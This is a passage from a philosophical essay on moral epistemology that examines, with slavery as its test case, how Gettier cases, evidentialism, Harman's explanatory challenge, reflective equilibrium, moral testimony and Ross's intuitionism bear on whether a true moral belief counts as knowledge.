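# Warrant and Moral Knowledge: What a True Moral Belief Needs to Count as Knowledge

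## What warrant is, and why a true moral belief can fall short of knowledge

Moral epistemology asks whether people know anything about right and wrong and, if so, how. Much of it applies general epistemology, the theory of knowledge, to moral beliefs. A moral belief, like any other, can be true without being knowledge. "Warrant" is a name for whatever distinguishes knowledge from mere true belief. Philosophers disagree about what warrant is, and the disagreement is especially hard to settle in ethics because nobody can check a moral belief by looking or measuring.

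The belief that slavery is wrong is a convenient test, since hardly anyone now doubts it. Crummett and Swenson, in *God and moral knowledge*, give it as an example of a moral fact that most people think they know. Consider four people who all hold it:

- Colin had no opinion about slavery. He tossed a coin, heads for "wrong" and tails for "permissible", got heads, and has firmly believed ever since that slavery is wrong.
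- Arthur got there by argument. Whatever the law forbids is wrong, he reasoned, and the law forbids slavery.
- Una learned it from her parents as a small child. She has never questioned it, or heard anyone she respects question it.
- Rosa has thought it through. She has read the testimony of people who lived in slavery, asked what could entitle one person to own another, and looked at the defences slaveholders offered, which she found worthless.

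Colin plainly does not know that slavery is wrong, because he guessed. Arthur is not much better off, since the same reasoning would have led him to see no legal or moral objection to slavery in any country that allowed it. Most people would say that Rosa knows. Una's case is the hard one. It is also the most typical, because people acquire many of their moral beliefs the way she acquired hers.

### Belief, truth, justification and warrant

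The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* sets out the three-part analysis from which most twentieth-century discussion started. On this analysis, a person knows something if and only if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. Belief here means outright belief, which is close to being sure, and not just leaning one way. Truth depends on how things are, whether or not anyone can show it. If a coin lands heads and nobody ever looks, it is still true that it landed heads.

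A belief is justified when it is reasonable or well supported for the person who holds it. This condition is meant to exclude cases like Colin's, as well as a case from Plato's *Theaetetus* in which a lawyer tricks a jury into a belief that happens to be true. Arthur has in effect tricked himself in the same way.

In ethics, the word "justified" has two senses that can be confused. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Epistemology, Moral*, distinguishes moral justification, which concerns whether moral considerations favour an action, from epistemic justification, which concerns whether the evidence favours a belief. Only epistemic justification bears on knowledge. A woman who lies to slave-catchers to protect a fugitive is morally justified in lying, but whether she is epistemically justified in believing that the lie is right depends on her grounds for that belief.

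It also matters whether someone who has good reasons for a belief holds it for those reasons. The encyclopedia gives the example of Ingrid, who ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous and comes to believe it is dangerous because a black cat crossed the street. Similarly, Arthur is surrounded by good reasons for condemning slavery, and may even be aware of some of them, but his belief rests on a bad argument about the law.

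The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga gave "warrant" its technical sense. In *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), he describes a born pessimist who believes, on no evidence, that the stock market will plunge tomorrow. Even if the market does plunge, the pessimist did not know that it would. Plantinga uses "warrant" for "that further quality or quantity", possibly one that comes in degrees, enough of which separates knowledge from mere true belief. This definition leaves open what warrant is. In Plantinga's own view, it depends on whether a person's mental faculties are working properly, but people can use the word without accepting that view.

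Plantinga used the neutral word "warrant" instead of "justification" for a reason that Oliphint (1995) explains in *Plantinga on Warrant*. The tradition Plantinga opposed tied justification to fulfilling intellectual duties, and a thinker can do her duty and still fall short of knowledge. Many writers use "warranted" more loosely, to mean reasonable or well supported. Huang (2025), in *Is Moral Knowledge Necessary for Moral Worth?*, for instance, calls someone's moral testimony "warranted" in a case where a listener would be justified in trusting it. A belief that is warranted in this looser sense can be false, or true by luck, whereas a true belief with enough warrant in Plantinga's sense is knowledge by definition.

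### How luck gets past justification

The three-part analysis lost most of its supporters after Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) described two cases that satisfy all three conditions but still seem not to be knowledge. His argument relies on the assumptions that people can be justified in believing something false, and that if someone is justified in believing one thing and correctly deduces another from it, she is justified in believing what she deduced.

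In Gettier's best-known case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he knows neither fact. His belief is true and justified, but he does not know it, because his evidence is about Jones and the belief is true because of facts about Smith himself.

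One can construct more cases like Smith's by starting with a justified false belief and deducing from it a conclusion that is true for an unrelated reason. An obvious repair is to require that the belief not rest on any false premise. That explains why Smith lacks knowledge, but other cases involve no premise at all. The Stanford entry describes a man in a park who sees what looks like a dog in the field. It is a perfect robot replica, but a real dog is lying out of sight a few feet away. His belief that there is a dog in the field is true, and he formed it by ordinary seeing, apparently without any inference.

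Bertrand Russell's stopped clock shows how a true belief can fall short of knowledge. In Plantinga's telling, a man glances at a clock that reads 3:43 and believes that it is 3:43. He is right, but the clock stopped exactly twenty-four hours earlier. If the clock had been running, the same glance would have given him knowledge. The fault lies in his surroundings, not in his eyesight or reasoning, and he cannot detect it at a glance. Crummett and Swenson apply the example to ethics, where a moral belief from a source with no suitable connection to moral truth might be correct in the way the clock is. They think evolution would leave moral beliefs in that position if nature is all there is, a claim that needs considerable argument.

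Some kinds of luck do not prevent knowledge. A woman who happens to look out of her window during a robbery is lucky to have seen it, but she knows that it took place. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* reports Michael Bergmann's view that knowledge is compatible with luck in having one's evidence, but not with luck in being right given that evidence.

Una's case is difficult here because she was lucky in her parents. If they understood why slavery is wrong and passed the belief on for that reason, her luck may be like that of the woman at the window. If they only repeated what everyone around them said, and would have repeated the opposite in a slaveholding town, her luck looks more like that of the man with the clock.

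### A Gettier case about morality itself

A Gettier case can easily have a moral conclusion without any error in the moral thinking. Suppose Rosa reads in a careful newspaper that a certain quarry uses forced labour, and concludes that its owners are acting wrongly. The reporter had confused two quarries, but by coincidence the one he named also uses forced labour. Rosa's conclusion is justified and true, but it is not knowledge. Her luck concerns only the facts about the quarry, and she still knows that forced labour is wrong.

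*Moral Worth in Gettier Cases* (Sinhababu 2024) gives a case in which luck bears more directly on the moral question. William has lent weapons to Ava and Beth. He pounds furiously on Ava's door and demands his weapon back. Ava texts her rabbi, whom she knows to be an excellent moral adviser, to ask whether returning it would be right, and he answers "No". A thief then steals the rabbi's phone. When William makes the same demand of Beth, she texts the rabbi the same question. The thief tosses a coin to decide how to reply, gets tails, and also answers "No". Both women believe, truly and with equal justification, that it is right to keep the weapon, but only Ava knows it.

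Beth had the facts about William and the weapon right but lacked the moral verdict, which a coin toss supplied. Sinhababu notes that she would have formed a false moral belief had the coin landed the other way, and that a wise man's judgement explains Ava's belief while a coin toss explains Beth's. He uses the case to argue that an action can deserve moral credit even if the person acting lacks moral knowledge. Huang rejects that conclusion, partly because a real Beth would ask the supposed rabbi for his reasons and might well expose the thief. But Huang, too, describes Beth as having a justified true belief without moral knowledge.

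One might still complain that Beth's mistake is a non-moral one, about who sent the message. A small change removes it. Take a young man who knows all the ordinary facts about slavery but has no view about its morality:

1. He puts the question to a teacher whose moral advice has been sound for years, so he is justified in trusting the answer.
2. The teacher receives the question and answers it sincerely. Nobody is impersonating anyone.
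3. On this one occasion the teacher relies on a false moral principle, that no one may ever work for another person's profit. The principle condemns slavery, but it condemns a baker's paid assistant just as firmly.
4. The teacher replies that slavery is wrong, and the young man believes it.

The young man's belief is true and justified, and every non-moral belief behind it is also true. The error is in the teacher's moral principle, which gives the right answer about slavery only because it condemns so much. (Anyone who accepts that principle can substitute another false one.) The verdict is perhaps less obvious than in Beth's case, since the teacher's principle is at least about work and who benefits from it. Still, the young man seems to be in Smith's position, because what makes slavery wrong has little to do with the reasoning that produced his belief.

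### What the believer can see, and what she cannot

Una cannot say much in defence of her belief. Whether that counts against her depends on whether internalists or externalists are right. Internalists hold that a belief's standing depends only on what the believer can reach by reflection or, according to some, only on the believer's mental life. Externalists hold that other facts also count, such as whether Una's parents were a reliable source.

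The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* explains the dispute about justification by comparing duplicates, people whose thoughts and experiences match exactly. Two Unas could be duplicates even if one had morally perceptive parents and the other's parents picked their moral opinions at random and happened to pick well. Internalists about justification say that both Unas are justified in believing the same things, while externalists can say that their justification differs. Internalists about knowledge make the more modest claim that knowledge requires some internal condition, such as good reasons available on reflection. They can accept that facts outside the believer's mind, such as a clock's having stopped, also prevent people from knowing.

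Each side has an example that seems to favour it. Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant who finds himself believing that the President is in New York. Norman has no evidence for this or for his clairvoyance. He is right, but his belief looks unreasonable. Amia Srinivasan replied with Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent who leaves a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist against Arabs. He is, and she picked up subtle cues without noticing, so she cannot say what gave him away. Srinivasan thinks Nour knows that he is racist. Nour's case is probably the better guide to moral belief, because people often make moral judgements without being able to state their reasons, whereas nobody has experience of being Norman. But her case persuades largely because readers are told that her sensitivity works, while Nour herself could not have distinguished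 it from prejudice by reflection alone.

Beliefs also differ in whether they rest on other beliefs. Arthur's belief is inferred, because it rests on his premise about the law. Una's belief about slavery is probably basic by now, meaning that it doesn't rest on other beliefs, whatever she first based it on. Philosophers care about this distinction because of a regress, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* lays out. If every justified belief needed another justified belief behind it, the chain would either go on forever or come back round to where it began. Foundationalists stop the regress with basic beliefs that are justified without inference, but they then have to explain how a moral belief could be one of those.

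A person can also lose justification or warrant. Philosophers call whatever takes it away a defeater and distinguish two main kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief false. The *Defeaters* entry gives the example of Mary, who believes she sees a sheep in a field until the owner tells her there are no sheep there. An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the basis of the belief. For example, a visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red, then learns that red lights are shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but their looking red no longer supports the belief that they are.

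A strong argument that slavery is permissible, if one existed, would give Una a rebutting defeater. Learning that her parents chose their moral opinions at random would give her an undercutting one. Evolutionary challenges to morality are mostly attempts to provide an undercutting defeater for moral beliefs in general.

Some philosophers hold that a fact the believer has never heard of can also stop a true belief from being knowledge. Beth's belief is reasonable even though a thief has the rabbi's phone, but the theft stops it from being knowledge. If she learned of the theft, she would lose her justification too. However, such a fact does not always destroy knowledge, even when learning it would shake the believer's confidence. In a well-known example, a witness sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. The witness does not know that Tom's mother has said that Tom was abroad and that his twin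 brother was in the library. The mother is a compulsive liar, and there is no twin. Hearing her statement would have troubled the witness, who still seems to know that Tom took the book.

### What the question takes for granted

Asking which of the four people knows that slavery is wrong assumes that slavery really is wrong. According to Sayre-McCord's *Moral Realism*, moral realists agree that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of these claims are true. Most arguments about evolution and God concern a stronger realism, which adds that the true claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes.

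Other views of morality change the question. Error theorists agree that moral claims are meant to state facts but think none of them is true, so on their view all four people are mistaken. Expressivists hold that moral language expresses attitudes. On A. J. Ayer's early version, calling a theft wrong just reports the theft in a tone of disapproval, so there is no moral truth to know. Later expressivists often allow talk of moral truth in a thinner sense, and for them the question becomes what makes condemnation a good attitude to have.

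Relativists accept that there are moral truths but hold that they depend on the standards of a society or a person. On simple cultural relativism, Una's upbringing is an excellent source of moral knowledge, because her society's teaching makes the belief true. Crummett and Swenson object that, on this view, slavery would have been acceptable in a society that approved of it and condemned the fight against it, and the abolitionists would have been the wrongdoers. A moral sceptic need not accept any of these positions. She can grant that there are moral truths, and even that Rosa is justified in her belief, but deny that anybody's grounds are good enough for knowledge.

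The word "naturalism" names two separate doctrines. Metaphysical naturalism holds that nothing concrete exists beyond the natural world, so there is no God, and that nature has no built-in purpose. Ethical naturalism holds that moral facts are natural facts, perhaps facts about pleasure or the satisfaction of preferences. Ethical non-naturalists deny this, often citing G. E. Moore's observation that one can always sensibly ask whether something pleasant is actually good.

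An atheist who thinks that nothing concrete exists outside nature can still agree with Moore and think that wrongness is not a property any science could study. An argument that people cannot have moral knowledge if there is no God has to address both her and the ethical naturalist, and the two may give quite different accounts of how people come to know that slavery is wrong.

### Tests for an account of moral warrant

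Philosophers have defended accounts of warrant based on evidence, self-evidence, reliability, proper function, or a non-accidental link to the truth. Four tests help judge how well each account suits moral belief.

1. It should exclude luck. Colin must not come out as knowing, and neither should Beth or the young man with the mistaken teacher. Beth is much the harder to exclude, because everything within her view is in order.
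2. It should let ordinary people know things. Few people have Rosa's reading or patience. If knowing that slavery is wrong required an ability to out-argue its cleverest defenders, many people who opposed it would not have known that it was wrong, and that is hard to believe. This does not mean that Una must pass no matter how her parents came by their views.
3. It should leave room for moral error. Sincere and intelligent people once thought slavery permissible, and some of them were surely as confident as Una is. Sayre-McCord points out that confidence, standing alone, is not really evidence of knowledge, especially when others are equally confident of the opposite. An account on which firm moral feeling is enough therefore fails. So does one on which the mere existence of past mistakes shows that nobody knows anything about morality now.
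4. It should explain how the belief is connected to the truth. A working clock has a mechanism that keeps its hands in step with the hour, and anyone who doubts it can open the case. If slavery is wrong whatever people think of it, a defender of moral knowledge has to describe what does the work of the mechanism for Rosa, and whether it does the same for Una.

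## Evidence: moral beliefs supported by reasons, coherence and testimony

Rosa seems to know that slavery is wrong, while Colin guessed it. One obvious difference between them is that Rosa has evidence, and evidentialists build a theory of justification on that difference. In *Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (1985) start from the fact that a person can believe a claim, disbelieve it or suspend judgement. They hold that an attitude is justified for her at a given time if and only if it fits the evidence she has at that time. Someone who looks at a green lawn in daylight is justified in believing that there is something green in front of her. The number of ducks in the world is as likely to be odd as even, so nobody is justified in believing that it is even, and the fitting attitude is to suspend judgement.

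People can also have good evidence for a belief without basing the belief on it. Arthur probably knows enough about slavery to have good grounds for condemning it, but his belief rests on his bad argument about the law. On Feldman and Conee's view, his belief is justified because it fits his evidence, but it is not "well founded". A belief is well founded only if the person bases it on evidence that it fits and isn't ignoring other evidence she has that would spoil the fit. Many philosophers call justification in Feldman and Conee's sense propositional justification, and well-foundedness doxastic justification. *Evidentialism and its Discontents*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, uses these terms for their distinction.

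Feldman and Conee count testimony as evidence, even for a small child, as long as it comes from people she has reason to trust. Una had reason to trust her parents, so what they told her counted as evidence. But she may no longer remember it, and Feldman and Conee leave open whether a person's evidence includes things she could recall only with prompting.

But a planter's daughter could have had the same kind of evidence for the opposite belief. If her parents taught her that slavery is permissible, and nothing in her experience yet suggested otherwise, her belief fitted her evidence. Feldman and Conee accept results of this kind and say that vicious beliefs can be justified. They argue that a physicist who misses a devastating objection because he is absorbed in admiring his own lecture is still justified in his belief. He may lack intellectual integrity, but his evidence has not changed.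 A planter who daydreamed through an abolitionist's speech would presumably be in the same position. This is easier to accept because most adult planters already had plenty of contrary evidence, since they watched people being flogged and heard them plead.

### What could be evidence that something is wrong

Most of what Rosa learned about slavery was not itself moral. She read that owners flogged people and sold children away from their mothers. David Hume complained that writers on morality slide from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be the case without explaining the step. As Sayre-McCord presents the point, a moral conclusion does not follow directly from non-moral facts, so anyone who draws one is relying on some moral principle as well. On this view Rosa's reasoning must have a form like this, where "D" stands for a non-moral description:

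1. Slavery is D.
2. Whatever is D is wrong.
3. So slavery is wrong.

For Rosa, D might be "a practice of treating people as property". But Arthur's argument has the same form, with "forbidden by law" in place of D. Both arguments are valid and have a true first premise. The difference between Rosa and Arthur lies entirely in the general premise, so the evidentialist has to explain how anyone could have evidence for such a premise.

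It is hard to see how Rosa's principle could itself be supported. If she derived it from a more general principle, the same question arises about that one. If she generalised from particular cases, she must already have judged that particular acts were wrong, and those are the judgements the principle was supposed to explain. She could stop at a principle that needs no further support, but then she has a basic moral belief, whose standing does not come from argument.

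Williamson (2022), in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*, thinks this picture is mistaken about most moral judgements. His example is the judgement that poisoning a man called Alex was wrong. People who make it are not aware of deducing it from a universal principle, and there is no evidence that they do so unconsciously. They are also usually more sure of the judgement than of any principle that would imply it. Suppose Rosa's principle is that forcing people to work against their will is always wrong, and someone reminds her of jury service. She should then doubt the principle, but she has no reason to become less sure that slavery is wrong. If all her confidence about slavery had come from the principle, doubting the principle should have made her less sure about slavery too.

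She could add exceptions to the principle, but the longer the list grows, the less likely it is that ordinary people had the principle in mind all along. A simple description, though, is likely to have counterexamples. Williamson mentions, for example, that poisoning Hitler in 1939 would not have been wrong.

His deeper objection concerns how a person could check a principle such as "whatever is D is wrong". The basic way is to suppose that some unspecified act is D and ask whether it would be wrong. To answer, she must already be able to judge an act wrong from a description, without relying on a further principle. If every such judgement required an earlier one, nobody could make the first. Weakening the principle to "acts that are D are generally wrong" does not remove the difficulty.

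Williamson proposes instead that people have a capacity to recognise wrongness, much as they can recognise that a killing was premeditated or a remark was rude. They can cite features of the case to support the judgement, so it still rests on evidence, but they do not deduce it. They can then use this capacity to formulate principles, and may later use the principles to correct it.

I think Williamson is right that moral judgement cannot be inference all the way down.

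That is compatible with evidentialism, since a belief can fit the evidence without following from it by deduction. But evidentialism then depends heavily on what counts as fit. A planter might have known every non-moral fact that Rosa knows and seen nothing wrong with slavery. If the belief that slavery is wrong fitted his evidence, he had justification for it but failed to appreciate it. If it did not, Rosa must have some evidence that he lacked, perhaps the fact that slavery seems wrong to her. Feldman and Conee admit that fit raises difficult questions, and they do not settle this one.

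### Harman and the burning cat

Even if people respond to cruelty as though they were recognising wrongness, those responses might be evidence only about the people themselves. Gilbert Harman's *Ethics and observation* (1977) raises this worry with an example. Someone turns a corner and finds a gang of children setting fire to a cat they have soaked in petrol. She sees that this is wrong without having to reason it out. Harman is willing to call this an observation. He says that all observation depends on what the observer already believes, and that a moral view can shape what someone sees just as a scientific theory can.

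He contrasts it with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and thinks, "There goes a proton." A proton helps to explain why he had that thought, because it caused the trail, which reflected light into his eyes. If his training and expectations explained the thought equally well by themselves, it would be no evidence of a proton. Harman's challenge to morality can be set out in the same terms:

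1. People have evidence for claims of a certain sort only if such claims sometimes help to explain why they observe what they observe.
2. What the children did to the cat, together with the onlooker's moral sensibility, is enough to explain why she thought it wrong.
3. The further claim that it really was wrong adds nothing to that explanation, and moral claims do not help to explain any other observations either.
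4. So people have no evidence for their moral beliefs.

A moral principle might still explain why burning the cat is wrong, but Harman argues that it does not explain why anyone thinks so. He thinks ethics differs in this respect even from mathematics. Nobody can perceive the number twelve, but physicists need mathematics to explain what they do perceive, and they never seem to need ethics for this.

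Harman himself thinks the first premise is too strong. Claims about the average American never explain an observation of any particular American, yet there is evidence for them, because facts about the average American are built out of facts about individual Americans. An ethical naturalist can say something similar about wrongness. If wrongness consists in, say, frustrating people's preferences, then the facts that make it up do explain things. Harman takes this possibility seriously but doubts that anyone can specify the reduction precisely. Schechter observes in *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics* that the challenge is strongest against realists who deny that moral facts are natural facts.

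Nicholas Sturgeon attacks the third premise. He asks whether people would have believed or done the same if the moral claim had been false, a test described in a lecture handout (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2009). If the children had not been treating the cat wrongly, they would have been doing something else, such as stroking it, and the onlooker would not have condemned them. Sturgeon also argues that the American anti-slavery movement would have grown more slowly if slavery had been less bad. If so, the badness of slavery helps explain why people came to oppose it.

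Sturgeon's test assumes that there are moral facts, just as Harman assumes that physics is roughly right when he explains the vapour trail. Schechter raises a better objection than circularity, which is that natural facts seem to provide the explanations in Sturgeon's cases. Slavery caused enormous suffering, and that suffering explains the opposition to slavery whether or not one calls the suffering bad. To answer Harman, Sturgeon would have to show that moral facts are indispensable to the explanation, not just that people find it natural to mention them.

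Williamson offers the realist some help. The exact physical details of the burning explain the onlooker's belief poorly, since she would have thought the same if the children had used lighter fluid. The wrongness of the act may match her belief better, because the act would have been just as wrong. This argument works well against a chemical explanation, but less well against the explanation that the children were tormenting an animal for fun, which is nearly as general and mentions no moral fact.

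Other philosophers think the demand for explanation is misplaced. Schechter describes David Enoch's view that a belief can also be justified by being indispensable to deliberation. Someone who agonises over a decision has to assume that the question of what she should do has an answer, just as a scientist has to assume that there are explanations to find. Even if this argument succeeds, it supports only the belief that there are some truths about what to do, and Rosa would still need evidence that one of them is about slavery.

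Elizabeth Tropman argues that the sceptic's demand undermines itself. As Tilley (2020) reconstructs her argument in *Moral Explanations of Moral Beliefs*, the sceptic says that a moral belief is credible only if a moral fact explains why someone holds it. Tropman argues that explaining a belief could lend credibility to the moral fact only if the belief were already credible, so the sceptic presupposes what he claims to doubt. Tilley replies that the sceptic is asking what explains the belief's existence, and that Tropman gives no argument that the belief must be credible before its existence can be evidence. Tilley seems to be right. If an eccentric neighbour insists that there is gas in the cellar, it matters whether a gas leak is the best explanation of his conviction, even to people who have never trusted him.

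Harman's demand makes sense, and a non-naturalist will struggle to meet it in the way a physicist can. But Harman has not shown that all evidence must work like the physicist's. Schechter's more careful version of the principle allows that some beliefs may start out justified on another basis, such as intuition, and lose that justification when the believer learns that the facts they are about explain nothing. The challenge then becomes a proposed defeater, as it is in arguments from evolution.

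### Reflective equilibrium

If people are entitled to start with some moral judgements, they can use them as evidence for and against others. John Rawls called the goal of this process reflective equilibrium, which a person reaches when all her judgements about particular cases agree with all her general principles. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls did not think anyone had reached it, but he thought a person's moral beliefs are justified to the extent that she comes close.

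Harman gives the example of the principle that, if you must choose between five people living and one dying or one living and five dying, you should always choose for the five to live.

1. Six accident victims arrive at a hospital. The doctor can save the most badly hurt of them only by neglecting the other five, who will then die. It seems right to save the five, which supports the principle.
2. Five other patients each need a different organ. A healthy man in Room 306, who has come in for routine tests, is a match for all of them. The principle requires the doctor to cut him up, which seems plainly wrong.
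3. The judgement and the principle cannot both stand. Most people keep the judgement and narrow the principle, so that it no longer covers cases in which saving the five means killing someone.
4. The narrower principle then has to face new cases. A pilot whose engines have failed can steer away from five people and towards one. He would be killing the one, but many people think he should steer, so the principle needs more work.

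The method lets people give up either the principle or the judgement in step 3, but they may not keep both. A committed utilitarian, for example, might keep the principle and conclude that her horror at the operation is a mistake.

Defending moral beliefs with other moral beliefs seems circular. Sayre-McCord replies that every subject is in the same position. Physicists rely on observations of the physical world to justify their theories of it, and nobody concludes from that alone that they know nothing. This is a fair answer to the charge of circularity, but it does not remove Harman's contrast, since physicists can also explain how their observations depend on what they observe.

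Prejudice is a more serious problem. A planter might believe that people fit only to serve may be owned, that the people he owns are fit only to serve, and that each of his dealings with them is therefore acceptable. His principles and judgements agree perfectly. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues more generally that however coherent a set of beliefs is, there are others just as coherent that contradict it. This is a problem above all for coherentists, who hold that mutual support is the only source of justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on moral epistemology records a related complaint that the method is morally conservative, because people who begin with the prejudices of their time may only make those prejudices more consistent.

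Sayre-McCord responds by requiring moral beliefs to cohere with non-moral beliefs as well. This makes the planter's moral view harder to defend, because it depends on a claim about what other people are capable of. He relies on enslaved carpenters and nurses for skilled work. He may also support a law against teaching slaves to read, which would be pointless if they could not learn. To make his beliefs coherent, he would have to reject either his claim about their capacities or much of what he sees every day.

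The answer works less well against a planter who makes no such claim but holds that the interests of his own people matter more than anyone else's. He need not be wrong about any non-moral fact. Most people in his position would not accept the same treatment from a stronger group, but a bigot who would accept it is consistent. To say that he is less justified than Rosa, one has to say that some of her starting points deserve more trust than his, and coherence cannot explain why they do.

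### Taking a friend's word for it

Much of the evidence people have for their moral beliefs comes from what others tell them. Suppose Ben learns of a farm that lends its workers money on terms they can never meet and forbids them to leave until they have repaid it. He is unsure whether this is wrong, because the workers signed a contract. He describes the arrangement in full to Rosa, whose judgement he has good reason to trust, and she tells him that it is wrong. He believes her without asking why.

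Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls this pure moral testimony, meaning a moral claim offered without reasons. Many philosophers find it odd to rely on it, though they would not find it odd for Ben to trust Rosa about how much the workers owed. One possible explanation is that he cannot get moral knowledge this way. Hills considers several arguments for that conclusion and finds them unconvincing. One is that reliable moral advisers may be hard to identify, and that moral disagreement gives people some reason to doubt any of them. But Ben only needs somebody who is right about this particular question, and widespread disagreement gives him just as much reason to doubt his own judgement.

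Hills thinks Ben lacks moral understanding. To understand why the arrangement is wrong, he would have to grasp the reasons, which she explains as having a set of abilities. He would be able to follow someone else's explanation, give one in his own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, supply the reasons for the conclusion, and do the same in similar cases. If he heard of a second farm that lends on fair terms and lets its workers leave whenever they like, he could say whether that arrangement was also wrong, and why. Rosa's verdict alone does not give him these abilities.

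According to Hills, this matters for the worth of actions as well as for future judgements. A person who does the right thing only because someone told her to is not responding to the reasons that make it right, so her action lacks a certain kind of moral worth. Hills does not conclude that deference is always wrong, since someone with poor judgement may do better to find a good adviser and follow the advice. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at spotting it. Jones thinks he should have taken the word of the women he knew.

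Williamson defends moral testimony with the example of a man who distrusts his own view of a decision because his interests are at stake, and who therefore accepts the verdict of someone with nothing to gain. If critics accuse him of giving up responsibility for his choices, he can answer that his first responsibility is to the people his decision will affect. He will not understand why the option is best, but he would not gain that understanding by refusing the advice. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) similarly argues that even if relying on testimony is less than ideal, it does not follow that anyone would understand more by ignoring it.

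Some of the oddness of relying on moral testimony may come from the examples. Hills reports Paulina Sliwa's observation that philosophers often imagine someone who needs to ask whether it is wrong to kill innocent people. An adult who had to ask Rosa whether slavery is wrong would likewise be alarming because he didn't already know, but asking her would be a sensible way to find out.

Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, also denies that understanding and knowledge are as separate as Hills believes. On her account, moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. She argues that Hills overlooks the importance of first-hand experience. Someone who has lived in slavery may understand its wrongness better than Rosa does, even if Rosa can explain it more readily.

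The two sides disagree less about warrant than they seem to. Hills and Williamson agree that testimony can give Ben knowledge. Robert Hopkins, whom *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* quotes, similarly holds that nothing in general epistemology stops people from learning moral truths from testimony, although some other norm may make it improper to rely on it. If that is right, Una may know that slavery is wrong even though she can't explain why, but she still lacks something else worth having.

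### Whether evidence is enough for warrant

Ben's case resembles that of the young man whose usually sound teacher condemned slavery because of a false principle about working for another person's profit. Both consulted an adviser with a good record, received a sincere answer and believed it. Their evidence is equally good, and both beliefs are well founded. But Rosa understood why the farm's arrangement was wrong, while the teacher was right by luck. If, as seems likely, Ben's belief is knowledge and the young man's is not, their evidence cannot explain the difference.

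Requiring stronger evidence would not help, because the teacher could still make a mistake on this occasion, however long and distinguished his record. An evidentialist might say instead that Ben has better evidence because he has the word of someone who knows. That gives the right result, but only by counting Rosa's knowledge as part of Ben's evidence, and it doesn't explain what makes Rosa's own belief knowledge.

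Feldman and Conee's theory is about justification, and they never claimed that evidence is all there is to knowledge. They concede that the theory does not explain how a justified belief is connected to the truth. They say that good evidence makes a belief probable, but admit that this sense of "probable" may resist a clear analysis. They also hold that in a world where most evidence was misleading, beliefs that fitted it would still be well founded. Such a world is plausible in the case of moral beliefs. A child in a slaveholding town could hear the same moral falsehood from her parents, teachers and minister, and have good reason to trust them all.

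## Self-evidence and moral intuition

A bigot's moral beliefs can fit together as neatly as Rosa's. If she is nevertheless better justified than he is, some of her starting points must deserve trust before she has argued for them. Ethical intuitionists think that people have starting points of this kind, because they know some moral truths without inferring them from anything else. Väyrynen (2008), in *Some Good and Bad News for Ethical Intuitionism*, sets out the standard argument for the view:

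1. If people have any moral knowledge, they infer it from wholly non-moral premises, infer it from premises that are partly moral, or have it without inference.
2. Nobody can reasonably infer a moral conclusion from wholly non-moral premises.
3. All inferred knowledge rests in the end on knowledge that is not inferred.
4. People have some moral knowledge.
5. So people have some moral knowledge without inference.

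The second premise is the gap between "is" and "ought" again, and the third is foundationalism.

Nicholas Sturgeon objects that the argument proves too much. Physicists cannot infer conclusions about unobservable particles from observations alone, because they also need some theory about unobservable things. By the same reasoning, they must know something about such particles without inference, which is hard to believe. Sturgeon would therefore reject the third premise. Väyrynen replies that people may have non-inferential knowledge of one subject and not of another, so each subject must be examined separately. Intuitionists can therefore still defend their view of ethics, but anyone who keeps the third premise must still explain how physicists know about unobservable particles.

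### Prima facie duties

The British philosopher W. D. Ross thought the starting points were general principles. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, considers someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose and could prevent a serious accident by breaking the appointment. He should break it, but the promise still matters. A utilitarian would say he should break it because that does more good. Ross asks the utilitarian to suppose that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B, who was promised nothing. If the amount of good were all that mattered, it would be a duty to break the promise. Ross thinks few people would accept this on reflection, and that only a much larger difference could justify breaking it.

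Ross concludes that a promise creates a "prima facie duty". An act is a prima facie duty when it has a feature that would make it one's actual duty if nothing else of moral importance were at stake. His list covers keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, returning kindness, distributing happiness according to merit (justice), benefiting others, improving oneself and not injuring others. Enslaving someone violates the duty not to injure others and the duty of justice.

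According to Ross, it is self-evident that these features count for or against an act. He means that a mature person who has given the matter enough attention needs no proof. It need not be evident to children, or to everyone at first glance. He compares this to arithmetic. A child finds that two matches and two more make four, finds the same with balls on a wire, and by reflecting on such cases comes to see that two and two must make four. Similarly, someone sees that keeping one particular promise is prima facie right, then that keeping another is, and eventually that keeping any promise is.

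Ross, however, treats verdicts about what to do all things considered as only probable opinions, because he restricts knowledge to what is self-evident or follows validly from something self-evident. These verdicts are neither, since every act has effects that nobody can foresee and there is no rule for weighing one prima facie duty against another. He compares such a verdict to judging how beautiful a poem is on the whole.

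On Ross's strict view, Rosa knows that injuring and degrading people counts against slavery, but she has only a probable opinion that slavery is wrong all things considered. His standard for knowledge is too high, since it would also exclude most of what people learn by looking or by asking others. Intuitionists do not need this standard because, as Väyrynen points out, their central claim does not imply that anyone's moral intuitions are infallible.

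Ross admits that he cannot prove his principles and can only ask readers who doubt them to reflect again. In his view, the convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people" are the data of ethics, and a theorist should reject one only if it conflicts with others that survive reflection better. But some slaveholding planters were thoughtful and well educated, so Ross needs to say more about why reflection should lead people towards the truth.

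### Audi's definition of self-evidence

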